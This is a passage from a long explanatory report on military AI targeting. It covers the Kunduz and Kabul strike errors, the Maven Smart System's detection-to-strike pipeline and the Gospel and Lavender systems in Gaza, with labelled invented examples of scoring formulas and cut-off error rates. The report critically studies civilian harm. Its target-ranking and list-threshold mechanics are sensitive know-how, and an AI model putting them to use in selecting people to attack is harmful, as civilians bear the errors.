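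On the night of 3 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship, an aircraft armed with heavy guns, was supporting US special forces, who were helping Afghan troops. The intended target was a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres from the hospital. Investigators blamed human errors made worse by failures of process and equipment. CENTCOM (2016) announced that aircraft now carry the no-strike list from take-off, so that crews depend less on communications after launch. This remedy suggests that communications failures contributed to the mistake.

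The crew had a physical description of the target, which the hospital roughly matched. They had already looked at the hospital once, and after contact with the ground force commander and the controller who directed air support, they turned the aircraft's weapons back to it. Both the commander and the crew believed that the aircraft was firing on the Taliban building. A general description can easily fit two large buildings a few streets apart, so people may agree on the description while thinking of different places. CENTCOM also found that the hospital had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night.

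The attack began at about 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, MSF staff told several US government representatives that someone was firing on the hospital. In a briefing reported in *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), General Joseph Votel described frantic calls and e-mails to US commanders in Kabul and elsewhere. With fighting all around the city, the recipients did not at first know who was firing. They relayed the warnings through several levels of command until the special forces commander on the ground realised what was happening and stopped the attack at about 2:38, some 19 minutes after the first warning. Investigators found that several US military personnel had responded inadequately during that time.

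The investigation counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders later put the number at 42, including 14 of its own staff.

The military took administrative action against 16 service members, including a general, with measures including removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Boards also reviewed the flight certification of three of the aircrew. Nobody faced a criminal trial, because senior commanders judged the errors unintentional. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but had not committed a war crime. CENTCOM said that term is typically reserved for intentional acts. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) pointed out that some interpretations of international law do not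 limit it in this way.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the strike team had watched its target for eight hours. The drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla that the team believed was carrying a bomb. Three days earlier, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an attack at the airport by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. The driver of the Corolla, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an aid group based in California. The other dead were two men and seven children. CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, lists the children's ages as between two and 16.

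General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, described the day hour by hour in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, US leaders at the airport and the strike team received more than 60 reports of imminent threats. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla as part of the next attack. Intelligence also indicated that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound, and as many as six drones watched it that morning.

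At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at the compound, where a third man met the two inside and gave them a bag. The drones followed the car from then on. It picked up another man with a bag and drove to the aid group's office, where the men later unloaded bags and jugs. Around the same time, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, men at the office loaded the boot with what the strike team judged to be explosives. According to NationofChange's *Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed* (2023), Ahmadi was carrying water containers. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. A man walked up to it, and the team took him for an accomplice. The missile struck two minutes later.

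Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, led a separate investigation. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Said found confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence so that it fits an existing belief. He explained in The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* that once an observer decides someone is suspicious, "every activity they take thereafter you start seeing it through that lens". He told Stars and Stripes (2021) that stress after the airport attack had contributed.

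A simple calculation shows why eight hours of video did not correct the mistake. Suppose there was at first a 1 per cent chance that the car belonged to an attacker. Aid workers, like attackers, collect colleagues, carry containers and drive home. If each of these acts is equally likely for both, seeing all of them leaves the chance at 1 per cent. If observers instead treat each act as twice as likely for an attacker, five such acts raise the odds 32-fold, and the chance appears to be about 24 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real effect, in which more observation makes a biased observer more confident without making the conclusion more accurate.

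McKenzie said that ISIS-K fired rockets from the first compound less than a day after the strike, so the team was right to watch it. But a visit to the compound was weak evidence against any particular driver, and the reports described one of the most common types of car in Kabul. McKenzie insisted that the strike was "not a rushed strike", yet at the same briefing he spoke of extreme time pressure and said that his forces had no time to study the target's normal pattern of life. Both statements could be true if the team spent most of the eight hours looking for signs of an attack and very little looking for an innocent explanation.

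The Corolla first stopped at the aid group's office at 9:35 a.m., more than seven hours before the strike. McKenzie's account implies that the strike team did not know whose office it was. If they had known, they would have had a reason to doubt that the containers held explosives, and they could have asked the group, which could have identified its employee. It is less certain that anyone could have asked safely during the evacuation.

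The team also failed to see the children. Its members believed the area was clear of civilians and reported only two men, one in the car and one beside it. To reduce the risk to bystanders, they waited until the car had stopped and set the missile to explode inside it. Said found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed in time. He said the child was "100 percent not obvious" even to an image analyst. The team therefore made both kinds of mistake, taking a civilian for a target and overlooking other civilians nearby. Spotting the child might have delayed the missile, but the team would still have been wrong about the car.

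After the strike, observers took a large fireball as proof that the car had been carrying explosives, but later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. US analysts concluded within three hours that at least three children had died, according to Central Command documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. On the day of the strike, the command's spokesman said there were "no indications" of civilian casualties. McKenzie said a statement about six hours after the strike acknowledged possible civilian casualties, but officials kept defending the strike until he admitted the mistake on 17 September. The documents became public only after The New York Times sued for them, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

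General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, had approved the strike on the advice of a strike team in Qatar, according to Janes. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he described "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. He left discipline to the chain of command, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody. If Said was right, ten civilians died in Kabul although nobody had broken the law, unlike in Kunduz, where commanders could point to rules that people had broken. That leaves the procedures to be changed. Said recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation, and that the military review how teams check for civilians.

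### What the strikes reveal about human review

These cases do not show how often human targeting goes wrong. Investigators studied them because the strikes had failed and because China, an international charity and journalists demanded explanations. A mistaken strike on a remote farmhouse might never receive the same attention. Tenet told Congress that the 1999 campaign had hit many hundreds of targets "with very few errors", but the number of known errors depends on how hard people look for them. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because when a reviewer notices that a supposed barracks is a school and removes it from the list, there is no strike to investigate. These strikes therefore cannot show whether people are better or worse than software at choosing targets.

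These strikes show that adding reviewers may achieve very little. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses one wrong target in ten. If they check independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If they all consult the same faulty record, the second and third may add nothing, and one in ten still gets through. Belgrade was close to this extreme, since reviews at the CIA, in Europe and at the Pentagon all accepted the same location.

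People outside the formal process made the most useful objections. The officer who doubted the location in Belgrade had no responsibility for the target, and the first warnings in Kunduz came from the hospital. This is an argument for human judgement, because people can know things that nobody has entered in a database. But their knowledge can prevent a mistaken strike only if they hear about the target in time and can reach someone with the authority to stop it. The Belgrade officer learned of the nomination by accident and could not get his doubts to a senior commander within three days.

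A Central Command spokesman quoted in The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* attributed such mistakes to incomplete or misinterpreted information. The two causes need different remedies. Software that automatically compared a gunship's aim point with the no-strike list might have saved the hospital in Kunduz, because the list was correct. The same software would not have prevented the bombing in Belgrade, where the list was wrong. In Kabul the list would have helped little, because the target was a moving car and people misinterpreted what they saw.

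## Maven: how the US system finds and ranks targets

The US military's main targeting software grew out of a project to help analysts watch drone video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones filmed far more than analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to search the video for people, vehicles and other objects. Some of the project's programmes now train models to recognise objects in images. Another, the Maven Smart System, is the platform on which officers see the results and plan strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform. The data company Palantir supplies most of the system's software.

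### From drone video to a targeting platform

Much of what the public knows about Maven's history comes from a 2026 book by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the book's depth but notes that readers may wonder whether officials sometimes gave Manson a curated view.

The project began with a demonstration. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. In training, people label the objects in thousands of images, and the software adjusts itself until its output matches the labels. One algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book.

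Maven's first field trial began in Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less trouble. The software analysed each frame of video separately, so a label flickered whenever the model recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also labelled everything in view. The special forces found the labels distracting and soon disconnected the software. The Maven team then sent a specialist in drone video to work beside them, and they began to use it again. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

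Google supplied some of the early algorithms but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after its employees protested. Cukor then asked Palantir to build a single screen for all the data. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, began testing the resulting system for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send Ukrainian forces "points of interest", as many as 267 in a day. These often gave the elevation, time and approximate location of a possible target.

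In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the Maven Smart System become a permanent programme in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

### From a detection to an approved strike

In the first step, detection, models search live video from drones or satellites, draw a yellow box around each possible target and label it. Analysts then check the labels, which describe what an object looks like, such as a truck or a radar dish, but not who is using it or why.

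The platform then merges the detections with other intelligence. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people previously had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson. CSIS lists drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents among the types of data the platform uses. The full list of sources is not public, but it probably includes the central database of targets and no-strike sites. This is an inference, based on planners' need for the database's records.

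Merging sources helps most when they are independent. A truck on video, a radar signal from the same spot and an intercepted call together are strong evidence, but feeds copied from the same old record don't corroborate each other, as the Belgrade bombing showed.

The merged information appears on a map that all users share. Cukor's original idea was a white dot that an officer could click to get coordinates for a strike. CSIS writes that the platform also shows information about friendly forces and civilian populations, so an officer may well see a hospital on the same screen as a target.

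Accounts of the next step, ranking, give more detail about ranking forces than about ranking targets. CSIS describes an algorithm that ranks the aircraft and other forces available for a strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can generate lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the platform can suggest possible targets. None of these accounts gives a formula or explains whether a nearby hospital affects a target's rank.

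An officer then picks a way to attack. According to Klare, the platform can propose the direction of attack and the munition. None of the three accounts mentions the collateral damage estimate, so it is unclear whether the platform calculates it or staff still do so separately.

A commander makes the final decision to strike, but the work leading up to it has changed. When Manson studied the process in 2023 and 2024, its designers counted six points at which a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. An Army artillery specialist told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), this specialist could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. The account shows that the platform allows approval at that pace, but one person's experience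 does not establish how most reviewers behave.

### What language models add

In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to Maven. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson explained that computer vision still finds the targets in images, while language models speed up the work around it. Officers can ask questions in plain language and get summaries of long documents. A former Maven official told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help develop courses of action. Klare reports that after an attack the combined system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

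Some descriptions of Maven are based on sales material. Palantir's 2023 demonstration, in which an officer asks an AI assistant about the battlefield and receives several plans, showed capabilities the company had not yet built.

The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) includes a more troubling report that the Pentagon even uses AI to evaluate whether a strike would be legal. Public accounts do not describe how this works. If a target's folder is out of date, a model that reads only the folder is no better able than a lawyer to detect the problem, and the lawyer can also call someone who knows the town.

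An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media makes what is probably the same claim, that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. The higher rate equals one target every 17 seconds. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits on Claude's use and has turned to other companies.

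### How accurate the detections are

A model's accuracy depends heavily on where it is used. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of pale, dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. Human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps reportedly identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time.

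These figures are old by AI standards, and engineers have since retrained the models. CSIS reports that the platform's performance has improved dramatically, but supports this with measures of speed and staffing rather than a newer accuracy figure.

A single percentage also doesn't show how many detections are false. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks. A model that recognises 60 per cent of tanks finds 12. If it also mistakes 2 per cent of the other 980 vehicles for tanks, it adds about 20 false positives, so only 12 of its 32 detections are correct. The share of false detections rises as real targets become rarer, so a model that works well against an armoured column may produce mostly false positives in a city.

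Even a perfect detector would not settle the main legal question. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted attack, describes algorithms that flag a disused community centre because unmarked trucks come and go. The trucks may belong to an army or to a charity delivering food, and a sharper image might not show which.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS still used this comparison in 2026.

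The comparison shows a large saving in labour, but not a hundredfold gain in judgement. In an exercise, there are no real civilian deaths to reveal a mistake. The figure of 20 people counts the targeting cell but not the engineers and image labellers elsewhere who had done part of the work in advance. The cell also matched the older one at urgent targeting, which is a different task from checking whether a building's database entry is still correct.

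Probasco also reported an ambition to help a commander make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is not long enough to order a new photograph and compare it with an old one, though some decisions are easy and not all of them are about strikes.

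### A ranking of three invented targets

The effect of a ranking depends on what goes into it. Suppose software scores each candidate target by multiplying the probability that it is military by its value and its urgency, each rated from 1 to 10. This formula is invented, and the real one may be quite different.

| Candidate | Probability | Value | Urgency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile depot | 0.9 | 9 | 5 | 40.5 |
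| Mobile radar on a hillside | 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 38.4 |
| Suspected headquarters in an office block | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 30.0 |

The depot ranks first, with a score of 40.5. If there were a hospital next door, the score would be the same, because none of the three inputs accounts for hospitals or their patients. An officer who looks at the map may notice the hospital, but one who works down the list may not.

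The designers could subtract 0.1 points for each expected civilian casualty. If a strike on the depot would probably kill or injure 30 people in the hospital, the depot's score drops by 3 to 37.5 and the radar ranks first. But if an analyst then raises the depot's value from 9 to 10, its score becomes 45 − 3 = 42 and it ranks first again, even though the danger to the patients has not changed.

Proportionality also involves weighing, but it rules out an attack if the expected harm is excessive, however high the target ranks. A penalty only moves the depot down the list. If there are enough aircraft to strike all three targets, the penalty changes only the order in which they are hit. It also does not require anyone to look for a smaller bomb or a better angle of attack.

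The first column has a similar flaw. If the suspected headquarters' urgency rises from 6 to 9, its score climbs to 45 and it tops the original list, although there is still an even chance that it is an ordinary office block. The formula lowers the score for doubt, but a high value can make up for the reduction. Under the law, doubt must be considered first. A commander who thinks that a building is as likely to be civilian as military can hardly claim an honest belief that it is a military objective.

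Designers could avoid both problems by replacing penalties with conditions that a target must meet before it is ranked. Software could keep a candidate off the list until someone has verified it, and hold back any target with a protected site in the hazard area until a commander has considered the harm separately.

Conditions and penalties both fail if the map is wrong. Suppose the hospital moved two years ago from the foot of the radar's hillside to the building beside the depot, and the map still shows the old address. The depot gets no penalty and scores 40.5, while the radar loses 3 points for a hospital that is no longer there and drops to 35.4. The penalty has made the list worse, because it widens the depot's lead when a strike on the depot would endanger the hospital. Reviewers may also be less alert if they believe the software has already checked for hospitals.

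### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept (Shabibi, 2026), reports that a farm worker named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends about 300 metres away. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven's software detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm.

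The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but has never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only with Manson's book.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is right, the commander wrongly treated the people in it as a threat, which was a failure of distinction. The public accounts do not explain what led the commander to that conclusion. Without Maven, the men might have driven past unnoticed. The detection ability that had revealed a hidden person in Somalia here brought a car to the commander's attention in the middle of a raid, when there was very little time to find out who was inside. Better detection means that commanders must identify more people, but it does not necessarily give them the evidence to do so.

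The Pentagon has acknowledged one civilian death in another set of strikes in which it used computer vision to identify threats. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and believes no military had previously admitted civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes. The admission does not establish that the software caused the mistake.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

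Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the figures from Airwars, which compiles records of alleged US strikes and the civilian harm attributed to them.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
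|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to a higher death rate per strike. The rise in the death rate is less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with such small numbers chance alone could produce the difference between one in seven and one in five.

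The figures do not show that Maven caused either change. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could only compare periods, not strikes with and without Maven. The special forces also disconnected the software soon after it arrived, so some strikes in the later period probably took place without it.

Looser rules for strikes are a strong rival explanation. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, US forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, even if that person did not threaten the United States, and fewer agencies had to vet a strike. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and adds that lower-ranking officers could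 approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors. The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes under them.

Maven may still have contributed, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes, and the number of strikes more than doubled. To test this better, researchers would need the Pentagon's own records of when operators had the software switched on, so they could compare similar strikes under the same rules. For now, the Somalia data don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, and only weakly support the claim that it made them more dangerous.

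### The case for speed and precision

Commanders value the platform mainly because it lets them act before the enemy can. If an army moves its missile launchers every hour, a slow and careful process may find their positions only after they have left. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the 2026 campaign against Iran that AI tools sift data in seconds, so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". According to CSIS, the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

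Supporters also argue that AI can protect civilians. One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten people killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This is partly plausible, because software that searches for people might have marked the child whom the strike team missed. But it would probably not have corrected the mistake about the driver. The faulty intelligence described a white Corolla, so software that identified the car correctly would have seemed to confirm it.

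Some specialists in civilian protection see similar potential. Lauren Spink of CIVIC told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that AI might help militaries improve their record, provided that people remain accountable. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* argues that states should use AI to protect civilians, as well as making sure that their military AI does not endanger them. An official quoted by Defense One (2024) said that in a large war with thousands of strikes an hour, US forces will need automation built with civilian harm in mind. These arguments concern what such tools could do, and a Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson that people always promise AI will save lives but "don't really specify how".

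The answer depends partly on how commanders use the time they save. Cukor said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software does the collecting, they could spend hours checking a target that previously got a few minutes, or they could keep to a few minutes and approve many more targets. If mistakes fell from 2 per cent of strikes to 1 per cent while the number of strikes rose from 200 to 1,000, the number of mistaken strikes would increase from four to ten. A faster campaign might still kill fewer people if it ended the war sooner. Manson pointed out in April 2026 that the United States had struck more than 12,000 targets in Iran without achieving its stated aims.

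## Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israeli officers have told journalists more about their targeting software than American officers have about Maven. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

The way the war began created the demand for targets. On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. The Israeli air force first worked from a "target bank", a database of people and places that analysts had vetted before the war. It used up much of the bank within days, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel,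 2026), an opinion essay, retells an exchange from an Israeli newspaper. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Five weeks into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

### What each system does

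Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that it draws on hundreds of algorithms, which search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. An intelligence analyst is supposed to vet each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

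Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, lists among Gospel's targets the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military reportedly attacks so that shocked residents will put pressure on Hamas. A strike carried out for that reason would be unlawful even if the software identified the building perfectly, because a building does not become a military objective just because attacking it would frighten civilians.

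Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm how it works. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the tool checks whether the person is a militant or who else is in the house.

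### From phone records to a list

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine. He interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war.

Engineers give the system data on people whom the military already regards as militants. It looks for characteristics they share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Human Rights Watch, relying on a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer, identifies the method as "positive unlabelled learning". The suspected militants are labelled in the data, but nobody has confirmed which of the other people are civilians, so it is hard to measure how often the system flags a civilian by mistake.

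Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses can raise a person's Lavender score. These probably became weaker signs of militancy once the war began, because the fighting displaced almost everyone in Gaza and people often lost phones or passed them on. The training examples may also have been wrong. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on these people's data will search for others who communicate as they do.

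An officer turns the scores into a list by choosing a cut-off and treating everyone above it as a possible target. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30,000 of 600,000 adults are militants, and that a test with a particular cut-off score correctly classifies 95 per cent of militants and 95 per cent of civilians. It flags 28,500 militants and 5 per cent of the 570,000 civilians, which is another 28,500 people. Half the people on the list are civilians because there are 19 civilians for every militant. To find the same 28,500 militants and produce a list that was 90 per cent militants, the test would have to clear more than 99.4 per cent of civilians.

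A higher cut-off gives a better but shorter list. The figures in this table are also invented, and the last row is the test just described.

| Cut-off score | Militants listed | Civilians listed | Total | Share who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 16,500 | 9% |
| 80 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 25% |
| 70 | 28,500 | 28,500 | 57,000 | 50% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 adds 25,000 names, and 20,500 of them (82 per cent) are civilians. The militants who are easiest to recognise are already on the list, so commanders who keep lowering the cut-off because they have run out of targets add a higher proportion of civilians each time.

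### What the officers claimed and how they knew

Four of the six officers +972 interviewed said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. B. described this as a peak and said that the number changed with the cut-off. The figure counts candidates, many of whom may never have been attacked.

The error rate comes from the military's own check, as the officers described it. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's targets and found 90 per cent of them correct. The military then allowed officers to adopt the lists without looking at the evidence behind each name. Unlike the 95 per cent in the invented example, this 90 per cent is the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged, so it already reflects how rare militants are. On a list of 37,000 names, it would mean 3,700 people were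 wrongly marked.

A sample of that size can measure the error rate to within a few percentage points, but only for the cut-off in use when the staff drew the sample. If officers later lowered the cut-off, the error rate probably rose. The measured rate also depends on what the staff counted as correct. According to +972, they checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's police and ministries as well as an armed wing. If they counted police officers as correct results, more than 10 per cent of the people on the list were civilians.

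The claim about 20-second reviews rests mainly on B.'s account of his own work. He said he spent that long on each junior suspect, dozens of times a day, and had "zero added value as a human". He said he checked only that the target was a man, because the two groups have no women in their military wings.

The Israeli military told +972 that it had no such kill list, that its systems are "auxiliary tools" for officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. International Business Times' *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* also quotes the military's denial that it uses any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives". That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists".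 He also said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The denial makes more sense if it refers to this procedure, in which the software proposed names and a person had to accept them.

### Seconds, minutes or hours

The Washington Post later found that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of how military cadets respond to advice from algorithms, cites the Post's investigation and concludes in a footnote that the earlier reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect".

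The Post's own findings do not go that far. Two of its sources said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male, which matches B.'s account.

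Kingsley's reporting suggests how both accounts can be true. At least eight officers said that verification varied from unit to unit. Some units would confirm a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. In others, three officers said, being listed by Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) again reported 20-second reviews, for what the military calls time-constrained targets, and that operators ran the AI systems with confidence levels as low as 80 per cent.

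So some units probably approved junior suspects as targets within seconds early in the war, while others took much longer. The newspapers may have interviewed some of the same people, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. None of them establishes how many strikes followed the shortest reviews.

Some officers defended the practice. One told +972 that verifying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army had to accept the errors. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He is right that an angry reviewer may approve anything, but that is a reason to use the software to restrain reviewers. In B.'s own account, the software mostly gave them more people to attack.

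Longer reviews would not have solved every problem either. A former senior official told the Post that reports to commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. Without that information, commanders could not treat the algorithm's predictions with more scepticism.

### Three stages of verification

The legal scholar Renato Wolf uses the +972 account as an illustration in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, without vouching for its accuracy. Wolf divides targeting with such systems into three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. A mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on a civilian, so Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to all three. Otherwise an attacker could carefully establish that a factory was a military objective, then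 lawfully bomb a similar one by mistake, having flown too high to tell them apart.

Legal qualification is the decision about which classes of people or objects the military may attack. According to B., the army sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and Lavender then included police officers and civil defence workers. Kingsley reports that the targets also included money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, whom many lawyers would regard as civilians. Reviewing each target individually cannot correct a definition that is too broad, because even if an analyst spent five hours confirming that a man was a money changer, the strike might still be unlawful.

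During classification, the military decides whether a particular person belongs to the class. B.'s check catches some errors at this stage. If half of the 28,500 civilians in the invented example were women, it would remove 14,250 names. But a third of the remaining 42,750 people would still be civilians, and the check could not find them because they are all men. The officers told +972 that Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. To find such errors, a reviewer has to examine the evidence behind the score.

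Wolf's main contribution to the debate is the argument that some precautions should be taken when the system is designed, before any reviewer sees a name. Commanders choose the method of classification, and somebody chooses the features that count as signs of membership. For Lavender, these precautions could have meant removing civil defence workers from the training data and checking a new sample whenever the cut-off changed.

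Identification and location come last, when the military must establish that the person in the house is the person on the list. Wolf points out that soldiers usually need only one of the last two stages. They ask whether a stranger is a fighter, or whether the man they have found is the commander they are hunting. A system like Lavender requires both answers, often at different times. If each answer is right nine times in ten and the errors are independent, 19 out of 100 strikes would be aimed at the wrong person.

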